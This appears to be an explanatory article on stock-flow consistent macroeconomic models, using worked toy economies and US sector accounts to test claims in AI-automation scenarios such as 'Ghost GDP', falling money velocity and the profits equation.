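# Stress-testing AI automation scenarios with stock-flow consistent macroeconomic models

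## How does a stock-flow consistent model work?

A stock-flow consistent (SFC) model is a macroeconomic model in which every payment has a payer and a receiver, and every surplus or deficit changes a recorded asset or debt. The model has two parts. The first is a pair of accounting tables, one showing what each group in the economy owns and owes, and the other showing what the groups pay one another over a quarter or a year. The second is a set of equations for how households, firms and governments behave, along with a choice of which variable adjusts when their plans are inconsistent. The accounting follows from the definitions, but the equations and the choice of adjusting variable are as open to dispute as the rest of economics.

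### Origins

*Stock-flow Consistent Modeling through the Ages*, a survey by Eugenio Caverzasi and Antoine Godin, traces the method to work the American economist Morris Copeland published in 1949. Copeland wanted to know where the money came from when national product grew, and where unspent money went when it shrank. He wrote a book on the subject, *A Study of Moneyflows in the United States* (1952). His lasting contribution was quadruple entry. When a household buys a coat, the accounts record the household's spending, the shop's revenue, the fall in the household's bank balance and the rise in the shop's.

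James Tobin and Wynne Godley turned the bookkeeping into models, according to *Stock-flow Consistent Macroeconomic Models* (Nikiforos and Zezza, 2017). In 1968, Tobin, who was at Yale, and William Brainard complained that economists readily admitted that financial markets and the "real economy" influence each other but seldom modelled this influence. Godley came to Cambridge after fourteen years at the British Treasury, and with Francis Cripps he organised his forecasts around the surpluses and deficits of whole sectors. He moved to the Levy Economics Institute in New York State in 1994. His book with Marc Lavoie, *Monetary Economics* (2007), gave the field a common framework just before a financial crisis that Godley's group became known for foreseeing.

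### The balance-sheet matrix

The first table shows what everybody owns and owes at one moment. Each column is a sector, a group the accounts treat as one unit, and each row is a kind of asset. Assets have a plus sign and debts a minus sign. The version here is a reduced form of the five-sector table in Nikiforos and Zezza's survey.

| | Households | Firms | Banks | Government | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
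| Fixed capital | | +K | | | +K |
| Deposits | +D | | −D | | 0 |
| Loans | | −L | +L | | 0 |
| Government bonds | +B | | | −B | 0 |
| Shares | +E | −E | | | 0 |
| Net worth | D + B + E | K − L − E | L − D | −B | K |

Every financial row sums to zero because each financial asset is also someone's liability, as when a household holds a bond that the government owes. Only fixed capital (buildings, machines, data centres) has no matching liability, so the net worth of the whole economy equals the value of its capital stock. *From debt crises to financial crashes (and back)* (2026), a model of stock price bubbles, starts from a table of this kind. In such a table, if share prices double and the capital stock stays the same, shareholders grow richer and the recorded net worth of firms falls by the same amount.

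Modellers have to judge how many rows to include. In reality, nearly every sector holds nearly every asset, but Nikiforos and Zezza warn that each added asset makes the model much more complex as well as more realistic.

### The transaction-flow matrix

The second table covers a period of time. Money coming in has a plus sign and money going out has a minus sign. Acquiring a financial asset counts as money going out, so a household that adds 10 to its savings shows −10 in the row for that asset.

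The smallest complete example is SIM, which Godley and Lavoie (2007) introduce in *The Simplest Model with Government Money*, the third chapter of their book. SIM has households, firms and a government, but no banks, investment or profits. Its only asset is money that the government creates when it spends and extinguishes when it collects taxes. Suppose that the government starts buying 20 of output per period in an economy where nothing happened before, and taxes income at 20 percent. With the spending habits described further on, the first period looks like this:

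| | Households | Firms | Government | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | −18.46 | +18.46 | | 0 |
| Government purchases | | +20.00 | −20.00 | 0 |
| Wages | +38.46 | −38.46 | | 0 |
| Taxes | −7.69 | | +7.69 | 0 |
| Change in money | −12.31 | | +12.31 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rows sum to zero because every payment has a recipient. Columns sum to zero because each sector must put any surplus somewhere and finance any deficit. *National Accounts as a Stock-Flow Consistent System, Part 1* (2020) restates the columns as three equations. Household wages equal consumption plus taxes plus the addition to their money holdings; firms' sales equal the wages they pay; and government purchases equal taxes plus newly issued money. In *Prolegomena to Realistic Monetary Macroeconomics*, Godley and Lavoie (2006) summarize the principle as "Everything comes from somewhere and everything goes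 somewhere" and use the same layout for a larger economy with banks, bonds and shares.

The last row of flows links the two tables. A sector's holdings at the end of a period equal its holdings at the start, plus what it acquired, plus any capital gain. If a household owns shares worth 100, their price rises by 10 percent, and it then buys another 5 worth at the new price, it ends with shares worth 115. The flow matrix records transactions, so it includes the purchase of 5 but not the gain of 10, which nobody paid. Modellers keep a separate revaluation account for such gains.

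These tables cannot determine output on their own. SIM's would still balance if households saved all their after-tax income. Output would then be 20, taxes 4 and the addition to money 16, and all rows and columns would sum to zero. The accounting rules out an economy in which firms sell 38 while their customers spend 30, but it is consistent with an output of either 38 or 20.

### Behavioural equations, and how SIM runs

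Behaviour does the picking. In SIM, households consume 60 percent of this period's disposable income (income after tax) and 40 percent of the money they held when the period began:

C = 0.6 × YD + 0.4 × H₋₁

Here C is consumption, YD disposable income and H₋₁ the opening stock of money. Firms produce whatever their customers order and hire the workers that this takes. Since disposable income is 0.8 of output Y, a line of algebra, which MacroStat's *Model SIM* spells out in the documentation of a modelling library, gives output in any period:

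Y = (20 + 0.4 × H₋₁) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8)

In the first period H₋₁ is zero, and output is 20 / 0.52, or about 38.5. The modelling package sfcr carries the calculation forward:

| Period | Output | Taxes | Consumption | Household saving | Money at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.46 | 7.69 | 18.46 | 12.31 | 12.31 |
| 2 | 47.93 | 9.59 | 27.93 | 10.41 | 22.72 |
| 3 | 55.94 | 11.19 | 35.94 | 8.81 | 31.53 |
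| 4 | 62.72 | 12.54 | 42.72 | 7.46 | 38.99 |
| 5 | 68.45 | 13.69 | 48.45 | 6.31 | 45.30 |
| Eventually | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Output keeps growing after the first period because the stock of money grows, even though nothing outside the model changes. The government spends 20 and collects only 7.69 in tax. Households hold the difference of 12.31, which is the government's deficit, as money at the end of period 1. In period 2 they spend 40 percent of it, about 4.9, on top of what they spend out of income. That spending becomes wages, households spend part of those wages again, and output rises by about 9.5. Higher output brings in more tax, so the second deficit is smaller than the first, but it still adds to the money stock.

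Each round closes about 15 percent of the remaining distance to the resting point. The process stops when tax revenue equals government spending, because the money stock stops changing only then. Taxes are a fifth of output and must reach 20, so output must reach 100. At that point disposable income is 80, and households consume all of it and hold money worth 80. They no longer save, although they still follow the same rule.

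The same rule implies a target for wealth. Household saving equals 0.4 times the gap between disposable income and the opening stock of money, so households in effect save until their money equals one period's disposable income. In the general case, the ratio of target wealth to income is (1 − α₁)/α₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the shares of income and wealth that households spend. Nikiforos and Zezza call this ratio a stock-flow norm. It keeps such a model from drifting, because if stocks never affected spending, debts or savings could grow without limit relative to income even though the accounts balanced.

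A change in thrift shows how much the norm matters. If households at the resting point become more cautious and consume 50 percent of disposable income instead of 60, output drops at once from 100 to about 86.7. Tax revenue falls too, so the government runs a deficit of about 2.7 and households accumulate money again. As their money holdings grow, spending recovers and output returns to 100, by which time households hold 100 in money, up from 80. Raising government purchases from 20 to 25, by contrast, moves the resting point of output to 125.

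So in SIM a slump in household spending reverses itself. This recovery isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the government continuing to spend 20 while its revenue shrinks, and on households no longer adding to their savings once they have enough. Neither assumption is an accounting identity, which is an equation that is true by definition. If the government instead cut its purchases in line with its revenue, the slump would not reverse itself, but the government's accounts would still balance.

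A full-sized model needs many more such rules. If it has *n* variables to determine and the tables supply *k* independent identities, the modeller must find *n* − *k* further equations. Nikiforos and Zezza sort these into five families, which cover how much each sector spends, how it finances a shortfall, how households divide their wealth among assets, how wages, prices and productivity move, and what banks and the central bank do. In a common version of the notorious investment equation, investment rises with retained profits, the use of existing capacity and firms' market value, and falls with firms' debts.

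As of 2017, researchers had paid little attention to productivity in stock-flow consistent models. Most models held it constant or let it grow at a given rate, which makes them awkward to use for studying automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is one attempt to fill this gap, and takes its accounting from Godley and Lavoie's book.

The tables also help the modeller check the code. In any complete set of accounts, one equation follows from all the others, so the modeller leaves it out and checks afterwards that it holds. SIM, for example, has no equation that sets the money households hold equal to the money the government has issued, but the two are equal in every period. If they were not, the code would be missing a payment somewhere. The sfcr package makes this check when it simulates a model. It also has a separate function that compares the transaction-flow matrix with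 the simulated figures and prints "Water tight!" when they agree. Godley and Lavoie's 2006 model has about eighty equations and cannot be solved on paper, so without such a test there would be little reason to trust a simulation of it.

### Closure

The last choice is the closure, the assumption about which variable adjusts to make the accounts balance. In SIM, output adjusts. Production rises and falls with orders, firms never run out of workers, and prices play no part. Most SFC models share this demand-led closure in some form, in both the short and long run, because their builders came mainly from the Keynesian tradition.

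Stock-flow consistent accounting does not require demand to determine output. Nikiforos and Zezza point out that neoclassical models, in which supply determines output, are or should be stock-flow consistent as well. If labour and machines fix output at 100 and households decide to consume less, something other than output has to change. For instance, interest rates or prices may adjust so that investment rises to absorb the extra saving. The accounting tables balance in both kinds of model, but the models lead to opposite conclusions about whether thrift is dangerous. The effect of a falling wage share also depends on whether demand or supply determines output.

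### An example economy with wages and profits

SIM cannot represent automation, because all its income is wages. The example economy adds profits, investment and two kinds of household, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

Output is 100. Firms pay 60 in wages, so the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is 60 percent. The other 40 is profit, and firms pay all of it to their owners. The government taxes both incomes at 20 percent, which leaves workers with 48 and owners with 32. Workers spend 90 percent of their after-tax income on consumption and owners spend 40 percent. These fractions are called their propensities to consume. Workers therefore consume 43.2 and owners 12.8, for a total of 56. Firms invest 22 and the government buys 22. The government collects 20 in tax, so its deficit is 2.

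| | Workers | Owners | Firms, current | Firms, capital | Government | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | −43.2 | −12.8 | +56 | | | 0 |
| Investment | | | +22 | −22 | | 0 |
| Government purchases | | | +22 | | −22 | 0 |
| Wages | +60 | | −60 | | | 0 |
| Profits | | +40 | −40 | | | 0 |
| Taxes | −12 | −8 | | | +20 | 0 |
| *Sectoral balance* | *+4.8* | *+19.2* | *0* | *−22* | *−2* | *0* |
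| Change in financial claims | −4.8 | −19.2 | | +22 | +2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firms have two columns because investment is a transaction between firms, such as a data-centre company buying chips from a chipmaker. The current column records sales and running costs, and the capital column records equipment purchases. The row in italics shows each sector's balance, which is its income minus its spending, including investment. The columns sum to zero when this subtotal is left out. The row below it shows how the balances turn into new assets and debts.

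After-tax income is 80 and consumption is 56, so private saving is 24. Investment of 22 plus the government's deficit of 2 also equals 24. The two totals must match because output equals consumption plus investment plus government purchases when counted by buyer, and consumption plus saving plus taxes when counted by how people use the income. Subtracting consumption and taxes from both sums leaves saving equal to investment plus the government's deficit.

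On the balance sheets, households' financial claims rise by 24 over the year. Firms owe 22 of this and hold 22 of new capital (ignoring wear and tear), and the government owes the other 2. The economy as a whole is richer by 22, the amount invested. The matrix doesn't show whether workers or owners bought the government's bonds, or whether firms raised their 22 by borrowing or by selling shares. The model would need a rule for dividing up wealth to determine that.

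With a demand-led closure, where demand determines output, these consistent numbers are also the model's only solution. Households consume 70 percent of all after-tax income, or 56 percent of output. Firms and government must buy the other 44 percent, and they buy 44, so output must be 44 / 0.44, or 100. If firms invested 1 less and everyone else kept the same spending habits, output would fall by about 2.3.

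The example covers only one year, though, and unlike SIM at 100, it is not in a steady state. If the year is repeated ten times, household claims grow by 240 and government debt by 20, but consumption does not respond because the consumption rule has no term for wealth. The example is adequate for checking whether a scenario's figures for a given year are consistent with each other, but it would be a poor way to forecast the tenth year.

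### From toy economy to country model

In a model of a real country, the columns come from the accounts of institutional sectors. Statistical offices publish the accounts for income and spending, and central banks usually compile the matching accounts for assets and debts. In *Macroeconomic policy evaluation in an SFC econometric model*, Chong, Mazier and Reyes (2025) list models of Argentina, the Netherlands, Vietnam, the United Kingdom, Tunisia, the United States and several other countries, and note that there is no standard way to build them.

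In *On the Design of Empirical Stock-Flow-Consistent Models*, Zezza and Zezza (2019) argue that modelers should start with a country's full balance sheets, identify which assets and debts matter for the question at hand, and simplify from there, rather than fit the country's data to a model from Godley and Lavoie's book. In the textbook models, the government is a net debtor and firms sell shares to pay for investment. They note that Ecuador's government owned more financial assets than it owed at the end of 2012, mainly because of its stakes in domestic businesses, and that American nonfinancial corporations bought more shares than they sold in 2017. A model of AI investment that kept the textbook assumption about shares would misstate how money gets from savers to firms.

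Published accounts also do not balance. A sector's surplus can be measured as saving minus investment or as assets acquired minus debts incurred, and the two should agree. For American households in 2017, Zezza and Zezza found a surplus of $735 billion using the first measure and $875 billion using the second. For the financial sector, one measure showed a deficit of $88 billion and the other a surplus of $326 billion. The modeller can keep such gaps as unexplained residuals, which preserves the data but clutters the model, or spread them over other variables, which simplifies the model but alters the data. *Theory and measurement in SFC models* (2025), which documents the data work behind one such model, reports that income and saving had to be corrected to keep the model consistent.

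The starting values of some stocks have to be set by convention. The European Commission's database puts the capital stock of twelve countries at 200 percent of GDP in 1995, then adds investment and subtracts depreciation. Modelers also need to be careful with interest, because the national accounts can record more than households receive. If households hold $2,000 in deposits at 1 percent, they receive $20. The accounts may use a reference rate of 2 percent, record $40, and treat the extra $20 as a purchase of financial services from the bank.

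In Greece, the two official sources disagreed about which sectors were borrowing. The statistical office's figures showed households as persistent net borrowers, while the central bank's showed them as net lenders until 2009. The total for the whole private sector was much the same in both, and Zezza and Zezza suggest merging households and firms into one column. This is sensible for a study of public and foreign debt, but it would be useless for an automation scenario, which is mainly about how income is divided between households and firms. Such a scenario would ideally also split households into workers and owners, as the example economy does. The sector accounts that Zezza and Zezza tabulate for the United States have a single column for all households.

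Once the tables balance, the modeller needs numbers for the behavioural equations. These can be estimated statistically from past data or calibrated, which means choosing values that make the model reproduce known figures. Many models combine the two methods. A large British model published by the Bank of England in 2016 uses estimates, calibration and some imposed restrictions.

The French model of Chong, Mazier and Reyes is a complete example. It includes firms, households, banks, the central bank and the government, all dealing with the rest of the world. Demand drives production, and prices follow a mark-up on labour costs and import prices. Each sector has a rule for what fills the gap when its spending and income differ. Firms issue shares, households borrow from banks, and the government takes on debt. Banks buy whatever public bonds are available. They also lend without restriction,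 so no simulation can show them refusing credit, however indebted households become.

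## What do the national accounts rule out, and what do they leave open?

### The sectoral balance identity

The example economy's accounts balance because what buyers spend on its output equals the income from producing it. Real countries also trade, so their accounts need a few more terms. Statisticians measure gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, both by spending and by income. The spending version is

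Y = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I is private investment (including goods that firms made and have not sold), G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports have a minus sign because C, I and G include foreign goods, which are not part of domestic output.

In the income version, profits that a firm keeps count as saving. A country also earns some income abroad and pays some to foreigners. If F is the difference, then

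Y + F = C + S + T

where S is private saving and T is taxes minus the benefits and interest that the government pays out. Substituting the first equation into the second and cancelling C gives

(S − I) + (T − G) + (M − X − F) = 0

This is the sectoral balance identity. The first bracket is the private sector's income minus its spending, the second is the government's, and the third is what the rest of the world earns from the country minus what it spends there. The first bracket can be split into households and firms, since each saves and invests.

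The identity doesn't show what causes a deficit. A government deficit may appear because households cut their spending and tax revenue fell, or because the government spent more and households saved some of the resulting income.

### The American balances

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (the Z.1 release) report a balance for each sector. The table below groups the figures published in June 2026 into the sectors used here. Firms include banks and unincorporated businesses, and government includes states and cities.

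| Billions of dollars, annual rate | End of 2024 (Q4) | End of 2025 (Q4) | Early 2026 (Q1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | +739 | +483 | +485 |
| Firms | +266 | +530 | +1,099 |
| Government | −2,415 | −2,139 | −2,941 |
| Rest of the world | +1,145 | +902 | +1,077 |
| Statistical discrepancy | +265 | +223 | +280 |
| Sum (apart from rounding) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discrepancy is the gap between the two measures of GDP, which should be equal but come from different surveys and tax records. It is a little under 1 percent of GDP, so a scenario that depends on a smaller shift between sectors can't be checked against these figures. Some published series don't show the gap separately. For example, the private-sector balance in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Domestic Sectors* (2026), $1,864 billion for early 2026, is the sum of the household balance, the firm balance and the discrepancy.

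The end of 2025 is a better guide to normal conditions than the first quarter of 2026, when the federal government made unusually large capital transfers (payments that statisticians do not count as the recipient's current income). These transfers rose to an annual rate of $763 billion, from about $100 billion in the previous quarter, and most of the money went to businesses. Without the transfers, nonfinancial corporations would have had a first-quarter surplus of about $19 billion instead of $578 billion.

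Unlike the firms in the example economy, American firms as a group ran a surplus at the end of 2025, during an investment boom. Nonfinancial corporations invested about $3.15 trillion in buildings, equipment and software, and retained profits and depreciation allowances slightly more than covered it. Individual companies borrowed heavily, which the total doesn't show. The government was the only sector in deficit, so its borrowing matched the other sectors' combined surplus.

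The household surplus fell by about a third during 2025. It is also a net figure, combining households that buy shares with households that take out loans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), household debt grew at an annual rate of 3.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 5 percent in the second, when it reached $21.4 trillion.

More recent output figures show that household spending rose in the third quarter of 2026, as did investment and government spending. Real GDP (output with price changes removed) grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, attributed that growth to AI investment and consumer spending.

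### Ghost GDP

In February 2026, the analysis firm Citrini Research published what it called a "thought exercise" about an economy disrupted by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that one of its main ideas was "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate as household income and spending. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2 percent in mid-2028 and share prices fall about 38 percent from their peak. According to a newsletter summary headed *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, nominal GDP (GDP at current prices) stays strong while household spending declines.

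Suppose that consumption in the example economy falls from 56 to 51 while output rises from 100 to 105. If firms still invest 22 and the government still buys 22, total spending is only 95, so 10 of the output has no buyer and the accounts don't balance. Some other kind of spending has to rise by 10. The table shows one way this could happen, through extra investment, next to a year in which output falls instead.

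| | Original year | Consumption falls, output rises | Consumption and output fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 56 | 51 | 51 |
| Investment | 22 | 32 | 22 |
| Government purchases | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Output | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Taxes (20 percent) | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Household surplus | 24 | 33 | 25 |
| Government deficit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Labour share that fits | 60% | 41% | 54% |

All three years balance, but the last row depends on behaviour. It shows the labour share that would produce the stated consumption if workers and owners kept their propensities to consume. When output rises, owners earn and consume more, so wages have to fall a long way before total consumption drops. When output falls, a much smaller shift away from wages is enough. Household spending can therefore shrink during a boom, but only if there is a large new source of spending and the labour share falls drastically.

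Firms can also provide the missing 10 unintentionally, by producing goods that nobody buys. Statisticians count the increase in unsold stocks as investment, so GDP holds up until the firms cut production. These stocks are the nearest thing in the accounts to output that reaches nobody, but they are a weak basis for a scenario about AI. Most of what AI produces is a service, which can't be stored, and an AI answer that nobody pays for adds nothing to sales.

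American inventories fell for a fifth consecutive quarter in spring 2026, the opposite of what a glut would produce. In *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*, Batten (2026) calls this very unusual outside a recession.

A milder version of Ghost GDP is consistent with the national accounts. An investment boom can raise GDP for years while wages and consumption barely move. Columbia Business School's *660 billion disconnect between corporate accounting and GDP* recommends reading GDP alongside real consumption per person, real wages and total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used), because capital spending alone cannot inflate these. This kind of output still circulates, because the money a company spends on a data centre becomes income for builders, electricians, chip designers and shareholders, some of them abroad.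 The accounts leave open how much of that income they spend.

### The price of work done by AI

Citrini's scenario has strong nominal GDP, so the price of AI's work matters. Suppose that lawyers in a town draft 1,000 wills a year at $500 each, and an AI service then takes over the work at $5 each. Spending on wills falls from $500,000 to $5,000, and the AI's output enters nominal GDP at the lower figure. A forecaster who values that output at the displaced workers' old wages will overstate nominal GDP.

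The effect on total GDP depends on what customers do with the $495,000 they no longer spend on wills. If they spend it on restaurant meals, nominal GDP is unchanged and real GDP is higher, because the town has the same number of wills and more meals. If they save it and nobody else spends more, nominal GDP falls. If the AI company instead faced no competition and charged the old price of $500, nominal spending on wills would stay the same, and the lawyers' former income would become the company's profit. Nominal GDP can stay strong in the way Citrini describes only if customers keep paying close to the old prices or spend the savings elsewhere.

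Real GDP is also hard to measure, because statisticians have to notice that the price has fallen. *AI Dark Output*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how they can miss it. If AI takes over the simplest legal documents, such as basic wills, and lawyers keep the complicated ones, a survey of lawyers finds that the average price has risen. The wills that AI drafts then drop out of measured output, apart from the few dollars that customers pay for them. This is the opposite of Ghost GDP, because people benefit from work that GDP does not include.

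A claim that household spending falls is also ambiguous without an assumption about prices. If households spend 5 percent less and prices drop by 8 percent, they buy about 3 percent more. Chen (2026) puts Citrini's ideas into equations in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* and acknowledges that falling prices could soften the crisis the paper describes. Chen also points out that fixed mortgage payments do not fall with prices, so a household with a large loan can be in trouble even when its wages buy more than before.

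### AI as a running cost and as an investment

GDP includes only final purchases, which keeps statisticians from counting the same work twice. How AI spending affects GDP therefore depends on who buys what.

| Purchase | How statisticians classify it | Direct effect on American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | Adds the full price if the supplier produces the service at home |
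| A firm pays for AI to answer its customers | Intermediate input | Adds nothing beyond the firm's own sales |
| A company builds a data centre | Investment | Adds the cost, minus imported equipment |
| A foreign firm subscribes to an American model | Export | Adds the price |

The second row matters most for displacement. Take a tax-preparation firm that earns 100 from households and pays 70 in wages, leaving a profit of 30. It dismisses staff who earned 40 and pays an AI company 5 to do their work. If the firm keeps its prices the same, households still spend 100 and GDP from this activity is still 100. The firm now pays 30 in wages and makes a profit of 65, and the AI company receives the other 5. Wages have fallen by 40 with no rise in output. If the AI company then doubles its fee to 10, the firm's profit falls to 60 and GDP is unchanged.

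Competition could also force the firm to cut its prices until its profit is back at 30. Households would then pay 65 for the same service, and GDP would be 35 lower until they spent the money they saved on it. Growing spending on AI services does not by itself support GDP in either case. A forecast that adds firms' spending on AI to the value of what those firms sell counts the AI twice.

A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, but the spending on imported equipment does not. If a company spends 100 on a data centre, including 60 on foreign hardware, investment rises by 100, imports rise by 60, and GDP rises by 40. In the second quarter of 2026, business spending on equipment and intellectual property was strong, but imports grew at an annual rate of 12.5 percent. Batten describes an estimate in which trade took 1.1 percentage points off growth.

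Some American income from AI is missing from GDP as well. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that the official figures miss most of the value added by the chip designer Nvidia because it outsources its manufacturing. The research group projects that including this value would raise measured real growth by 1.78 percentage points by the end of 2028. That would be a large error, since 4.3 percent growth is a strong quarter for the US, and it is again in the opposite direction to Ghost GDP.

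### The Citadel Securities reply

The best-known accounting objection to Citrini is *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities (Flight, 2026). Flight argued that AI is a productivity shock, which lowers costs and expands what the economy can produce. Firms either cut their prices, which lets customers buy more, or earn higher margins, which gives them more to invest. If real GDP rises, then "something must be rising on the demand side", whether consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. A scenario with surging productivity, collapsing demand and rising measured output therefore violates an accounting identity.

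This is correct, and it rules out the literal form of Ghost GDP. A small qualification is that "demand" in the identity includes unsold stock, so the spending side can rise for a while even if no customer wants more.

The objection depends on the words "rising measured output". Productivity can rise sharply while output falls. If output drops by 5 percent and hours worked drop by 15 percent, output per hour rises by about 12 percent. AI may also raise potential output, which is what the economy could produce with its workers and machines fully used, while actual sales decline. The last column of the table of three years describes such an economy, and its accounts balance.

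Flight accepts that such a contraction is possible. In the body of the essay, he says that labour income must fall without a compensating rise in investment, fiscal transfers or external demand. This is close to what the identity requires, but it omits that owners could also fill the gap by consuming more out of their higher profits, and workers by saving less or borrowing.

The essay's conclusion sets much stricter conditions for a sustained negative demand shock: faster adoption, near-total substitution of labour, no fiscal response, "negligible investment absorption" and no limits on the growth of computing power. The accounts do not require all of these. In the example, output is 5 percent lower with a labour share of 54 percent, which is far from near-total substitution. Investment need not be negligible either, since it only has to rise by less than consumption falls if government purchases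 and trade are unchanged.

Consumption is about two-thirds of American GDP, so a 5 percent fall in consumption would remove a little over $1 trillion a year. Flight puts AI capital spending at $650 billion. If other spending stayed the same, that spending would have to rise to about $1.7 trillion to keep GDP level, and higher if some of the equipment were imported.

Flight has other reasons to doubt that a contraction would come. He expects AI adoption by firms to be slow at first and then level off, as it did with earlier technologies. If demand for computing power made it more expensive than human labour for some tasks, firms would keep the workers. He also expects democratic governments to respond to mass displacement. These arguments are sensible, but they are forecasts about firms, costs and politics, so someone could reject them without contradicting any accounting identity.

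The weakest step in Flight's argument is from profits to spending. He writes that "profits can be reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent", but firms and shareholders can also use them to buy bonds or pay down debt. American firms as a group already kept $530 billion more than they invested at the end of 2025. Higher margins make investment easier to finance but don't ensure that it happens. It is also unclear who provides the higher profits if wages and household spending are falling.

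### Does the velocity of money have to fall?

Citrini's scenario includes a declining velocity of money. Velocity is nominal GDP divided by the stock of money:

V = PY / M

where P is the price level, Y is real output and M is the money stock. If nominal GDP is 100 and households and firms hold 50 in cash and deposits, velocity is 2. The word suggests banknotes passing from hand to hand, but the figure is only a ratio, and it falls whenever money grows faster than nominal GDP.

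Nominal GDP can be strong while velocity falls, provided the money stock grows. If nominal GDP rises by 3 percent while velocity falls by 10 percent, the money stock must rise by about 14 percent. A scenario that combines the two needs an account of who created the extra money (for instance, banks by lending or a central bank by buying bonds) and why people chose to hold it.

Chen goes further and presents a proof that velocity falls with the labour share unless the government redistributes income. The paper defines Ghost GDP as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of labour income. If output grows by 5 percent and labour income by 2 percent, Ghost GDP is 3 percent. Provided that both rates are real or both are nominal, this is the rate at which the labour share is falling. That is worth measuring, but it does not show how much output fails to circulate.

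Chen's velocity formula, without redistribution, is

V = V₀ × [c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)]

where s is the labour share, c is workers' propensity to consume, and V₀ is a constant. The bracket is the share of output that households consume. Owners' propensity to consume is set at 1 − c, so if workers spend 90 percent of their income, owners must spend 10 percent. Chen gives no reason why the two should add up to one, and in the example economy they don't.

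More seriously, the proof assumes its result by taking velocity to be proportional to consumption's share of output. But velocity is total output divided by the money stock, and output includes investment and government purchases. Suppose the labour share in the example economy falls from 60 to 50 percent, which lowers consumption from 56 to 52. If investment rises from 22 to 26, output is still 100, and if the money stock is still 50, velocity is still 2. Under Chen's assumption, velocity would fall by about 7 percent.

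Velocity can also fall sharply without any change in the labour share. In SIM, the small model in which all income is wages, output in the first period is 38.46 and households hold 12.31 in money at the end of it, so velocity is about 3.1. In the steady state, output is 100 and money is 80, so velocity is 1.25, a fall of 60 percent. Velocity falls because households build up savings and money is the only asset they can hold.

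A lower labour share could still reduce velocity if owners keep more money in the bank, relative to their income, than workers do. If owners instead put their profits into shares and bonds, velocity need not fall. The effect depends on how households divide their wealth among assets and on what banks and the central bank do.

As evidence, Chen notes that the velocity of M2, a measure of money that consists mostly of cash and bank deposits, fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, and that the labour share has fallen by about 19 percent from its 1960 peak. The timing fits badly, because velocity peaked 37 years after the labour share did. The sizes do not fit either, because velocity fell by 36 percent. Under the paper's assumptions, Chen's formula implies that a 19 percent fall in the labour share would lower velocity by at most 19 percent, and only if workers spent everything they earned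 and owners spent nothing.

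## If wages fall, where can profits come from?

In Citrini's scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, companies begin laying off staff in early 2026, and their margins then widen and earnings beat forecasts. A single company can profit from layoffs because its former employees buy very little of what it sells. But firms as a group sell much of their output to people who live on wages, so if they all cut wages at once, most of the extra profit has to come from other buyers.

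### The profits equation

*Profits* (Levy, 2000) traces the equation to Jerome Levy, an American who ran a small business selling knit goods wholesale. In 1908 he was spending $1,000 on rent, merchandise and wages and expecting to get $1,100 back, and he wanted to know where the other $100 came from. He had an answer by 1914. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki reached the same result about thirty years after Levy began, with a shorter derivation.

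Take an economy without foreign trade. The income from output consists of wages and profits, and the buyers of output are workers, owners, investing firms and the government, so

wages + profits = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment + government purchases

Workers divide their wages between consumption, taxes and saving. Putting those three terms in place of wages lets workers' consumption cancel from both sides. Subtracting all taxes from both sides then turns profits into after-tax profits, and government purchases into the government's deficit. What remains is

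after-tax profits = investment + government deficit + owners' consumption − workers' saving

In the example economy, 22 + 2 + 12.8 − 4.8 = 32, which matches the after-tax profits in its accounts. For a country that trades, the right-hand side also includes net exports.

*Answering the Critical Question That Few Ever Ask* (Levy, Farnham and Rajan, 1997) explains that investment adds to profits because of how firms record it. When an airline buys a plane, the manufacturer records a sale, but the airline records no cost until the plane starts to wear out, because it has swapped cash for an asset of equal value. Workers' saving is subtracted from profits because firms count the wages that workers save as a cost but do not get them back as sales.

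Their version of the equation replaces owners' consumption with dividends and taxes on profits, and subtracts the saving of all households. This suits published statistics, which don't separate owners from workers. In the example economy, where firms pay out all their profits and owners pay the tax, the equation gives profits before tax of 22 + 2 + 40 − 24 = 40.

### Which way causation runs

Kalecki thought that the spending on the right-hand side determines profits. He reasoned, as heteconomist's *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki* explains, that owners can decide how much they spend but not how much they earn. A restaurant owner, for example, can choose to buy a new oven but can't choose how many customers come in.

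The algebra does not prove that spending determines profits, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose supply fixes output at 100 and bargaining fixes wages at 60. Profits before tax are then 40 regardless of planned spending, and if owners consume 3 less, something else, such as investment, has to rise by 3. The equation still holds, but profits no longer depend on spending. Kalecki's reading therefore needs a demand-led closure.

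Levy and colleagues defend the same direction of causation by tracing the order of payments. A household that saves part of a paycheque immediately reduces some firm's revenue, while a change in profits affects households only later, through dividends and hiring. This argument is convincing over a few months but weaker over several years, because firms with high profits invest more, which helps determine the next year's profits.

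Owners' consumption also depends on profits. In the example economy, owners spend 40 percent of their after-tax income, so the other sources must supply the remaining 60 percent. Those sources total 22 + 2 − 4.8 = 19.2, so owners' after-tax income is 19.2 / 0.6 = 32.

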